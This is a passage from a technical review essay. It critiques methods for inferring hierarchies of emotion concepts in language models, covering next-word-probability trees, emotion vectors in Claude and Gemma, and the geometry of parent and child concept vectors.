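Several further checks have the same limitation. The researchers replaced "emotion" with "sentiment" in the prompt, tried versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Related emotions still clustered together, so the grouping does not depend on GPT-4o's sentences or on one prompt. The researchers also tested 126 words from a wheel of wine aromas. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each word, and Llama 405B completed "The aroma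 described in this sentence is". Aromas from the same category of the wheel also clustered together.

A separate experiment measured how well Llama 405B recognises emotions. For each of the 135 words, GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios that conveyed the emotion without naming it. Llama 405B picked the intended word in 15.2 per cent of cases, but it picked a word from the correct one of Shaver's six groups in 87.1 per cent. A flat list of six groups of near-synonyms would produce the same gap, because a scenario written for "glee" may fit "delight" just as well. The gap is therefore not enough to show that the model organises emotions in a hierarchy.

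Llama 405B's predictions carry some information about the specific emotion, since its accuracy of 15.2 per cent is more than three times what it would get from identifying the group alone. On a test with equal numbers of scenarios per word, a model that always found the right group but used no other detail of the scenario would be right in $6/135$ of cases, or 4.4 per cent. This is true whether it guessed at random within the group or always gave the same word for each group.

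The study also assigned Llama 405B one of 26 personas in the prompt. The model's recognition accuracy was higher for personas with longer trees ($r = 0.84$) and lower for several underrepresented groups.

### Word totals decide which word is the parent

The matrix $C$ is symmetric, which means that $C_{ab} = C_{ba}$. The two scores for a pair of words therefore have the same numerator, and, as with any pair of conditional probabilities, only the denominators decide which is larger. In the example, the row totals of 1.60 for joy and 0.50 for optimism are simply the sums of their columns in $Y$. Joy is the parent because the model gives it more probability overall. (If the emotion words receive only part of the probability after a sentence, that sentence counts for correspondingly less in these totals.)

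This link, like the one between grief and funerals in memoirs and local news, could reverse with a different collection of texts, even with the same model. In the actual study, the totals depend on the mixture of sentences GPT-4o wrote, and asking it for "diverse" emotions doesn't determine how often each one occurs.

Word frequency is a reasonable guide to generality, since people use "fish" more often than "cod". *More than Just Frequency?* (2021) compared methods for predicting which word in such a pair is more general, in English and German. The predictions of three established methods overlapped strongly with one another and correlated highly with predictions from word frequency alone. The emotion trees are a more extreme case, because the totals alone determine the direction of each link. A tree that places "sadness" above "grief" may be correct, but its only evidence for that order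 is that the model predicts "sadness" more strongly across the whole collection.

### What the appendix assumes and proves

An appendix to the paper gives the score a probabilistic interpretation. Okawa and colleagues assume that $Y_{na}$ equals $P(a \mid s_n)$, the model's estimate of how likely emotion $a$ is to describe sentence $s_n$, and that all sentences are equally likely. They then write

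$$C_{ab} = \sum_n P(a \mid s_n)\, P(b \mid s_n) \approx N\, P(a, b)$$

for a large number $N$ of sentences. Dividing by the row total gives $s(a \to b) \approx P(b \mid a)$. Under this interpretation, $a$ is a child of $b$ if $b$ is likely when $a$ is present, and more likely than $a$ is when $b$ is present.

The derivation needs two further assumptions, and both fit a hierarchy poorly. The first is that the two emotions are independent given the sentence, which is required for the product of their probabilities to equal the probability of both. But if grief implies sadness, they are not independent, and the probability of both is the probability of grief. The second is that exactly one of the 135 emotions is present in each sentence, which is required for the row total, $\sum_i C_{ai}$, to stand for $P(a)$. In that case, no emotion could imply a different one.

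Comparing a word with itself makes the failure obvious. Optimism's score with itself is $0.17/0.50 = 0.34$, about half its score with joy. If the score measured the probability that one emotion implies another, it would be 1, since every optimistic text is optimistic. A larger sample does not help, since a thousand copies of the three sentences would give the same scores.

The score instead measures how readily one word replaces another. Suppose each row of $Y$ adds up to 1, and we pick a sentence at random and draw two words independently from the model's probabilities for it. Then $s(a \to b)$ is exactly the probability that the second word is $b$, given that the first was $a$. In the example, 0.66 means that if the model answers "optimism" and we ask again about the same sentence, it will answer "joy" about two times in three.

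Because these are probabilities for a single second word, the scores from $a$ to all words, including $a$ itself, add up to 1. A word can therefore have at most three parents at a threshold of 0.3, and at most one at 0.5. Inclusion has no such limit, since grief can imply sadness, unpleasantness and several other things with probability 1 each. The older rule in Anoop, Asharaf and Deepak (2016), *Learning Concept Hierarchies through Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, which Okawa and colleagues cite, requires this strict inclusion among the documents in which the concepts occur. The emotion score could never satisfy this rule, because to reach 1 the parent would need all the probability after every sentence where the child also had some.

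The fixed sum also complicates the finding about model size. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 words after every sentence, every score is 0.01 and no links form. If it puts all its probability on one word each time, no two words ever share a sentence, so again no links form. GPT-2 may have produced no tree because its predictions were too diffuse, regardless of how it represents emotions. Varying the threshold only partly addresses this problem, because a model with diffuse predictions might need a far lower threshold than a confident one. A better test would compare the models after adjusting their probabilities to be equally spread out.

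### Many emotions, one next word

The appendix's stated assumption, that the probability of a word equals the probability of the emotion, is doubtful too. Only one word can come next, so the probabilities of all the candidates must sum to 1. A text can be entirely sad and entirely about grief, but the model can't give both words a probability near 1.

Holtzman, West and colleagues described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), where "computer" and "PC" split the probability of what may be a single answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability a word $\ell$ loses to its synonyms as $P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)$, where $G_\ell$ is the set of all its synonyms, including $\ell$ itself, and $x$ is the prompt. If a model gives joy 0.4, happiness 0.35 and delight 0.1, and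 we treat the three as synonyms, the loss for joy is 0.45.

In an emotion tree, this competition can link two words that are equally general. Suppose the model gives joy a probability of 0.6 and happiness 0.4 after every happy sentence, and gives both words zero elsewhere. Happiness then scores 0.6 towards joy, and joy scores 0.4 towards happiness, so the algorithm makes happiness a child of joy, even though the words differ only in how much probability the model gives them.

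Competition can also remove a correct link. Suppose that every grieving text is sad, and that the model gives grief 0.9 and sadness 0.1 after each of them because "grief" is the more precise word. If the model gives grief no probability after other texts, grief's score towards sadness is 0.1, and a threshold of 0.3 rejects the link even though every grieving text is sad. A vaguer model that gave grief 0.3 and sadness 0.7 would score 0.7 and get the link. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms before building the tree would fix the problem for joy and happiness, but not for grief and sadness, which are not synonyms and which the tree is meant to distinguish.

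Experiments confirm that next-word probabilities are a poor guide to how strongly a model would endorse each label. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to list all the labels that apply to a text. The models tended to concentrate probability on one label at a time and suppress the others, including labels they produced soon after. On tweets with 11 possible emotions, the second label a model gave differed from the second most probable label at the first step between 48 and 69 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

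Ma and colleagues gave their models ten worked examples in the prompt, so their results don't carry over exactly to Okawa and colleagues' single unfinished sentence. The concentration was also weaker in the 8B model before fine-tuning, where the top emotion for a tweet typically received about 40 per cent. But these models are closely related to those in the emotion study, and the task is nearly the same. The assumption that $Y_{na}$ measures the presence of emotion $a$ looks wrong for them.

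A better test of inclusion would ask about each emotion separately, for example "Is the writer sad?" and "Is the writer grieving?" A high probability for one emotion would not force down the other, so both could approach certainty. Researchers could check whether the probability of sadness is high whenever the probability of grief is, including on texts for which the model would never choose "sadness" as its one-word answer.

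### Word choice and internal features

Even a perfect hierarchy in the model's answers would not show how its internal features are organized, because the matrix $Y$ contains only output probabilities. The algorithm does not identify a direction for joy or check whether such a direction is active when the model represents optimism. A network could store the two emotions along unrelated directions and still assign probability to both words after the same sentences, because later computation combines whatever the activations contain. The paper's description of the trees as "internal emotion organization" therefore goes beyond what its method can show. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compares its own behavioural results with this study, makes the general point that claims about outputs and claims about activations need different evidence.

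In their one analysis of the models' internals, Okawa and colleagues applied ordinary hierarchical clustering to representations of the 135 emotions. Larger models had deeper hierarchies, but the groupings diverged from the psychological ones. Okawa and colleagues take this as a point in favour of their own tree, which they consider a more accurate picture of what models understand about emotions. But the result is at least as good a reason to think that the outputs and internal representations are structured differently. The clustering method may also have been a poor fit.

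Independent evidence indicates that a model's word choice can change a lot without much change in how it represents the text. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) studied seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 GoEmotions comments. Adding the list of 28 permitted labels to the prompt raised the accuracy of the six larger models from at most 16 per cent to between 21 and 27 per cent, but barely changed the clusters in the models' activations. The list mostly helped the models to produce an allowed word.

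Those activations divided most clearly into two clusters, which largely separated positive from negative emotions. With 28 clusters, pairs of labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as pairs from different families, which agrees with the grouping in the emotion trees. But unlike the trees, the match between clusters and the 28 labels did not improve steadily with model size. It rose across the three Llama models, fell between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and hardly changed between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All of these models have far fewer than 405 billion parameters, so the result doesn't refute the trend in the trees, but it doesn't support extending that trend to the activations either.

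The emotion trees only support a finding about word choice. Llama models predict related emotion words as substitutes for one another, in groups that partly match the groups people make when they sort cards. This holds for several prompts and sources of text. The output probabilities cannot show whether the activations place a general emotion above a specific one, because that depends on directions in activation space.

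## What similarity between emotion vectors can and cannot show

The most detailed study of such directions is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic. The researchers computed a direction for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models. They were not looking for a hierarchy, but they found groups of similar emotions and two broad axes, which could be mistaken for an ordering from general to specific.

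### From stories to vectors

The researchers had Claude write short stories on 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For every combination of topic and emotion it wrote 12 stories, or 205,200 in total. In each story a character feels the emotion, but the prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

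$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j} m_j .$$

The researchers also tried to reduce the influence of variation unrelated to emotion. They recorded activations on emotionless dialogues and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They took enough of these directions to explain 50 per cent of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector.

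Steering experiments provide causal evidence that the model uses these directions. When the researchers steered Claude with 35 of the vectors as it chose between pairs of activities, each vector's effect on the choices was roughly proportional to how well its activation had predicted choices without steering ($r = 0.85$).

### Ten groups of emotions

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity,

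$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\lVert v_a \rVert \, \lVert v_b \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Fear and anxiety had a high similarity in Claude, and joy and sadness a negative one. Sofroniew and colleagues also divided the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres and assigns each vector to the nearest. With $k = 10$ it produced these groups, which Claude named.

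| Group | Size | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, ecstatic, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, content, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, grateful, sympathetic |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, greedy, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, depressed |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
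| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, annoyed, enraged |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, surprised, disgusted |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, grief-stricken, guilty |

This grouping partly matches Shaver's tree, which also puts both grief and guilt under sadness. But it has no separate group for surprise, and it places "disgusted" with fear, while Shaver's tree places disgust under anger. It also puts "compassionate" and "sympathetic" together, while Shaver's tree separates them.

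The exact boundaries between the groups deserve little weight. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, in the version not trained as an assistant. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it is the closest replication so far, with public code and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because k-means starts from random centres, Hollowell ran it 50 times and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The runs scored 0.686 on average against one another and 0.660 against Claude's ten groups, so Gemma's groups resemble Claude's about as much as they resemble those from another run on Gemma. The stable groups were joy, anger and fear.

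The number of groups is also a choice. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on a compressed version of the newer Gemma 4 31B, reports 15 groups, including separate ones for embarrassment, for nostalgia, and for surprise mixed with confusion.

### Valence, arousal and what is left over

Sofroniew and colleagues then applied PCA to the emotion vectors. The first component explains 26 per cent of the variance and orders the emotions from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15 per cent and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. (Some of the study's figures are labelled 27 and 14 per cent instead.) For the 45 words that also appear in an older study of human ratings, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. The researchers also compared 14 layers and found that the pattern of similarities between emotions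 changes little from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

The valence result fits a tree and a plane equally well, but arousal is more informative. Playfulness and outrage are on opposite sides of Shaver's tree, yet both are at the aroused end of the second component. A DAG could represent this by making "aroused" a second parent of both, but a tree allows each node only one parent. The arousal axis is therefore the best evidence in these vectors against a strict tree, although it is also the finding that replicates worst.

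Two further studies looked for both axes in open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied the small models Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used a shorter list of 27 emotions.

| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
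| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | up to 0.76 | up to 0.17 or 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.83 | up to 0.21 or 0.41 |
| *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* | open instruction-tuned models | up to 0.89 | up to 0.54 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The studies used different valence and arousal scores, and figures given as "up to" come from the best of many layers, which makes the result look stronger. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original.

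The two arousal figures for each model come from two sets of stories. The correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories written by Apertus, but it rose above 0.4 in both with stories written by Gemma. The arousal measured in emotion vectors therefore depends partly on the texts used to derive them.

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the correlation of 0.67 depends on the word list and the layer. When Hollowell repeated the PCA on random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, which probably explains the weak result in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. In layers before the 27th of 46, the correlation was unstable and even changed sign. Arousal is therefore not reliably one of the main directions in which emotion vectors differ, but the vectors do contain information about it. A linear fit that combined several components to match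 a given set of arousal scores recovered those scores at 0.87 in one of the models with the shorter list.

Cosine similarity also has technical weaknesses. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) computed vectors for 21 emotions in twelve models. Across five model families, the tables of similarities between emotions agreed well, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. But when the vectors came from text the model generated, changing details such as the number of prompts or the layer cut the agreement between two tables for the same model to 0.02 or 0.03. In one very small model, where almost all activations point in nearly the same direction, the table barely matched any other model's. Agreement between studies is therefore informative only if they extract the vectors in the same way.

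A plane of valence and arousal that fits the broad pattern does not rule out a hierarchy of finer groups within it. Even in Claude, the first two components leave 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, and in Gemma 2 the third component is nearly as large as the second (11.6 and 13.4 per cent). Anger and fear are a likely example of finer groups. They are close together in Russell's plane, but k-means puts them in separate groups in both Claude and Gemma 2.

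### How much comes from the words in the stories

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry of their emotion vectors very surprising. They expected that a simple embeddings model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show something similar, and they treated the result as a sanity check.

Hollowell tested a version of this idea by building emotion vectors from the same stories, using only the fixed vectors that Gemma looks up for each token before its first layer, regardless of the surrounding text. The first component already correlated with valence at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 deep inside the network. The whole table of similarities had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the table from deep inside the network. Only arousal was largely absent, at 0.18.

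Much of the grouping doesn't require computation by the network's layers. Stories about afraid characters and stories about scared characters presumably share words for racing hearts and shaking hands, even when they name neither emotion. A tree built from these similarities might mostly reflect the vocabulary of short fiction.

### Why similarity cannot identify a parent

Even if the similarities did reflect how the network organises emotions, they wouldn't show which of two emotions is more general, because $\cos(v_a, v_b) = \cos(v_b, v_a)$. In Gemma 2, "afraid" has a similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.933 with "terrified". These two numbers don't show that the first pair are synonyms and the second differ in degree, or that "afraid" is broader than "terrified".

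Emotion vectors can be ordered by length, but there is no good reason to treat length as a measure of generality. Hollowell interprets it as a matter of scale. The shortest vectors in Gemma 2 include those for fairly general words such as "troubled", "upset" and "distressed", but length also rises with valence ($r = 0.41$), and the longest vectors include those for "playful", "kind" and "hysterical".

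Hierarchical clustering doesn't supply the missing direction either. It repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left, so it produces a tree for any set of vectors. For example, four emotions could lie on a circle, as in Russell's plane, with "pleased" at 0°, "astonished" at 80°, "miserable" at 170° and "sleepy" at 270°. If the similarity of two groups is the average similarity between their members, the algorithm first joins "pleased" with "astonished", then "miserable" with "sleepy". If "astonished" is at 100° instead, the algorithm first joins it with "miserable", then "pleased" with "sleepy". Both trees look like taxonomies, although the emotions are just points on a circle.

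In any such tree, every emotion word is at the tip of a branch, and the branching points are groups of vectors with no emotion word attached. So "sad" and "grief-stricken" can be neighbours, but the method can't put one above the other. Sofroniew and colleagues use it only to arrange the rows of a chart, and Hollowell explicitly makes no claim about the ordering.

Both clustering methods also assign each emotion to only one cluster at any one level. K-means put "nostalgic" in the Despair and Shame cluster and "sentimental" in the Compassionate Gratitude cluster. If nostalgia is both pleasant and sad, it belongs under two parent categories, but these methods can show only one of them.

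### No "off" state

A more direct test of inclusion would be to check whether the sadness vector is active whenever the grief vector is. Hollowell came close to this by correlating the strengths of each pair of emotion vectors across 831,703 tokens of ordinary text. The correlations closely matched the cosine similarities ($r = 0.907$ over 14,535 pairs), so the similarities predict which vectors are active together on text outside the stories. However, the tokens came only from the documents that activated the vectors most. Correlation is also symmetric, like cosine similarity, so it cannot distinguish sadness being active whenever grief is from the reverse.

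Measuring coverage instead requires a cut-off, as it does for any feature that varies continuously. The strength of an emotion vector on an activation $x$ is the projection $x \cdot v_e$, which can be positive or negative and is almost never exactly zero, so the vector has no "off" state.

The cut-off for counting an emotion as active can determine whether one emotion appears more general than another. Hollowell uses each vector's own 90th percentile to display strong activations. If we used that as the cut-off, every emotion would be active on the same number of tokens, a tenth of the total. Then $P(b \mid a) = P(a \mid b)$ for every pair, so no emotion could count as more general than another.

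A single cut-off for all the vectors lets them be active at different frequencies, but a vector with a high baseline would then be active on most texts and become a parent of nearly everything, whatever emotion it stands for. Hollowell tested twelve scenarios that each suggest one emotion, and the intended emotion never had the highest raw projection, because some vectors have a much higher baseline than others. Correcting for the baselines put the intended emotion among the top 15 every time, though Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the first result.

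### What subtracting the mean removes

The natural top of an emotion hierarchy is emotion in general. If all 171 sets of stories raise a shared "emotional text" component, that component is part of the mean. Subtracting the mean then removes it from every vector, and no later analysis of those vectors can recover it.

The subtraction can also distort relations lower in the hierarchy. Suppose there are only three emotions and activations have three perpendicular components, one each for emotion in general, sadness and loss.

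| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, -\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$ |
| Sadness | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(0, \tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$ |
| Grief | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ |

In the middle column, grief has everything that sadness has, plus loss, as one would want for a child and its parent. Their cosine similarity is 0.82. After the subtraction, sadness has a negative amount of loss, and its similarity to grief falls to −0.32. Its similarity to joy falls from 0.71 to the same value, so sadness no longer appears closer to grief than to joy.

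Subtracting the mean makes the 171 emotion vectors add up to zero, which forces some of the similarities between them to be negative. This effect is much weaker with 171 emotions than with three, and sadness and grief are similar in Claude. But because some similarities have to be negative, the negative similarity between joy and sadness is weak evidence that the model represents them as opposites. Every similarity computed this way also depends on the word list, because the mean does.

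One could look for the missing top node by comparing the mean over all emotional stories with the mean over neutral texts. The neutral texts in this study wouldn't be suitable because they are dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, so the difference would also reflect the contrast between stories and dialogues.

Labelling each story with only one emotion creates a separate problem. The sadness vector comes from stories written for "sad" and leaves out those written for "grief-stricken", but if sadness includes grief, its average should cover both. The procedure treats a parent and its child as alternatives, as does the use of a single next word in the emotion trees.

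Differences between vectors avoid at least the problem with the mean. Apart from the components found on neutral text, $v_{\text{grief}} - v_{\text{sadness}}$ equals $m_{\text{grief}} - m_{\text{sadness}}$, because the mean cancels. In the example, the difference is $(0, 0, 1)$ with or without subtracting the mean, which is the loss that grief adds to sadness. Geometric tests for a parent and its child can use such differences because, unlike a cosine, they change sign when the two emotions are swapped.

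## Hierarchy as geometry: parent directions and child offsets

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of hierarchy on such differences. In this theory, every concept has a vector with a definite length, and the offset from a parent to its child (the child's vector minus the parent's) is perpendicular to the parent's vector. The vector for joy would then be the vector for emotion plus a perpendicular offset. The theory covers only a model's last step, the choice of the next token. Its main examples are animals and plants, but critics soon tried it on emotion words.

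### Concepts as vectors with a length

By the final layer, a language model has condensed the text $x$ into one vector $\ell(x)$, and each token $y$ in its vocabulary has a vector $g(y)$. The probability of the next token depends only on their dot products:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\ell(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\ell(x) \cdot g(y'))} .$$

Park and colleagues associate each concept with a set of tokens. The set for "mammal" includes "dog" and "cats". Mammal is below animal in the hierarchy because the set for "animal" contains every word in the set for "mammal". This is inclusion again, but between sets of possible next words rather than sets of texts.

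Suppose we add a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to $\ell(x)$. Animal words should become more likely. Park and colleagues also require that nothing else changes, including the choice between kinds of animal, because a vector that favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". This requirement is strong. Adding the vector changes the log-odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ by

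$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0)),$$

whatever the text. For "dog" against "parrot" the change has to be zero, so all animal words must have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. The same goes for all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes their dot product zero.

The shared value for animal words also determines how long the vector should be. Park and colleagues set the length of $\ell_w$ equal to the projection of the concept's words on its direction, so that

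$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2 \text{ if } y \text{ has the attribute } w, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

They expect training to produce a narrow scatter around these values, not exact equality. Even this weaker prediction may fail for emotions. If sadness is a fuzzy category, as Rosch's account implies, "grief" and "homesickness" should score differently.

### The causal inner product

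Whether two concept vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. Multiplying every token vector $g(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every text vector $\ell(x)$ by $A^{-\top}$ preserves all dot products between texts and tokens, so the model's predictions stay the same. The angles between token vectors can change, however, so the predictions alone do not determine which angles are meaningful.

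Park and colleagues choose the coordinates by appeal to meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. The researchers estimate it by whitening,

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]),$$

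where $\gamma(y)$ is the token's original vector and the mean and covariance are those of the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the token vectors vary equally in every direction. The results depend on this step. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the mean, the offsets were no longer perpendicular to the parents.

### Why the offset is perpendicular to the parent

Adding the offset from emotion to joy makes joy words more likely relative to other emotion words, so the offset represents a contrast within emotion. Adding the emotion vector must not change the relative probabilities of different emotion words, so the emotion vector and the offset are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

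A shortcut leads to the same result if we take a concept's vector to be the average of its words' vectors. Every joy word is an emotion word, so its dot product with $\ell_{\text{emotion}}$ is $\lVert \ell_{\text{emotion}} \rVert^2$. The average of the joy words has the same dot product, and therefore

$$\ell_{\text{emotion}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{joy}} - \ell_{\text{emotion}}) = 0 .$$

A parent is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any two of its children. Park and colleagues also prove that successive steps down the hierarchy, such as from emotion to sadness and from sadness to grief, are perpendicular to each other.

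Here is a small example in three dimensions, with emotion at $(2, 0, 0)$.

| Concept | Vector | Offset from emotion | Dot product of offset and emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | $(2, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0 |
| Sadness | $(2, -\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(0, -\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | 0 |
| Anger | $(2, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(0, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | 0 |

Each offset has length 1, and the tips are $\sqrt3$ apart, so the tips form an equilateral triangle. A triangle is the simplex for three points, as a tetrahedron is for four. Park and colleagues prove that mutually exclusive concepts form a simplex (though not always a regular one) if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If joy, sadness and anger were on one line, moving along it could not make anger more likely without also changing the odds of joy against sadness. Annoyance, anger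 and rage might be on such a line if they differ only in degree, so in principle, checking for a simplex could distinguish emotions that differ in kind from those that differ only in degree.

The cosine similarity between emotion and joy is 0.89 in either order, but the cosine between one feature and its offset to the other depends on the order. It is 0 between emotion and the offset from emotion to joy, and −0.45 between joy and the offset from joy to emotion. For two siblings, such as joy and sadness, it is −0.39 in both orders. A child is also always longer than its parent, because by Pythagoras $\lVert \text{child} \rVert^2 = \lVert \text{parent} \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{offset} \rVert^2$. Length did not distinguish children from parents in this way among the emotion vectors in Claude and Gemma 2.

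The example omits the theory's requirement that a joy word score in full on joy and emotion and zero on sadness and anger. Because emotion is the exact average of its three children here, meeting that requirement would require offsets of length $2\sqrt2$ instead of 1, which would make joy, sadness and anger perpendicular to one another. Any three perpendicular vectors of equal length therefore satisfy the theory if we call their average the parent, whatever the three vectors represent.

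### The tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and places these sets under more general ones. Each concept's word list included the words of all its descendants. They kept concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. WordNet is not quite a tree because some concepts have several parents, so they used only one parent for each.

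To estimate a concept's vector, the researchers looked for a direction along which the concept's words have similar, high scores. They fitted it on 70 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that most WordNet concepts have a direction of their own at the final layer.

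They also calculated how adding a vector that contrasts two concepts changes the log-odds between words. The table gives the mean change over all pairs of words, with the standard deviation.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast below it | Change in the contrast below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
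| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The first vector multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. On average it leaves the odds between reptiles and mammals unchanged, but for a pair of words one standard deviation from the mean, the odds still change by a factor of more than three. Because the vectors were estimated from the full word lists, the table shows only how well they fit those words.

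The main prediction also held. Across the noun hierarchy in Gemma, the cosine between a parent and the offset to its child was close to 0, and the results for verbs and for LLaMA-3 were similar. In Park and colleagues' two controls, the cosine was far from 0 with a randomly chosen concept as the parent, but close to 0 again with shuffled vectors, even though shuffling removes all the meaning and leaves only the nesting of the word lists.

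### How much of the geometry comes free

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perpendicular offsets and simplices are trivial consequences of whitening and high dimension. They ran the original code on two new sets of words. One had emotion words from ChatGPT grouped under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, with "nostalgia" under sadness, for example. The other had around 100 random objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", in each of five nonsense categories. Both sets produced plots much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed a simplex. The same patterns appeared when they replaced Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones.

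Golechha and colleagues begin their theoretical argument with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens, so whitening can make all token vectors perpendicular. They imagine six tokens, a to f, call the first three "bleggs", and make each of the three a separate kind of blegg. The theory's relations then hold for these invented categories. (They represent "blegg" by the sum of its three token vectors, but the offset from "blegg" to each kind is perpendicular to the "blegg" vector only if that vector is the average, as Park and colleagues' rule for the length requires.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in $n$ dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 for Gemma.

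High dimension explains some of the results. In high dimension, a parent will be nearly perpendicular to the difference between two unrelated vectors, and a handful of random points almost always forms a simplex. But high dimension doesn't explain why the offset from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. If a child $c$ is perpendicular to a random parent $p$, then $p \cdot (c - p) = -\lVert p \rVert^2$, and for vectors of equal length the cosine between the parent and the offset is −0.71. This is why the random-parent control gave values far from 0. For the bleggs, the parent is the average of its own children, so the nesting of the lists makes the offset perpendicular.

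Park made a similar point in reply to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He agreed that the first version of his team's paper lacked baselines and described the ones they had since added. To break the nesting, they drew a separate random 70 per cent of the words for each concept, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all the words in its child's sample. With the real vectors the cosine stayed close to 0, while with shuffled vectors it fell to about −0.2. Simple arithmetic gives similar values if all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The expected cosine is then −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.14 for one with a fifth.

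The real vectors pass this test because words of one category have a component in common, which any large sample will reveal. That rules out random lists of words, but it doesn't rule out an arbitrary parent made from real categories. Suppose we invent the concept "mammal or tool" and its vector is the average of a mammal vector $m$ and a tool vector $t$ of equal length. The offset to mammal is $(m - t)/2$, and

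$$\frac{m + t}{2} \cdot \frac{m - t}{2} = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2}{4} = 0 .$$

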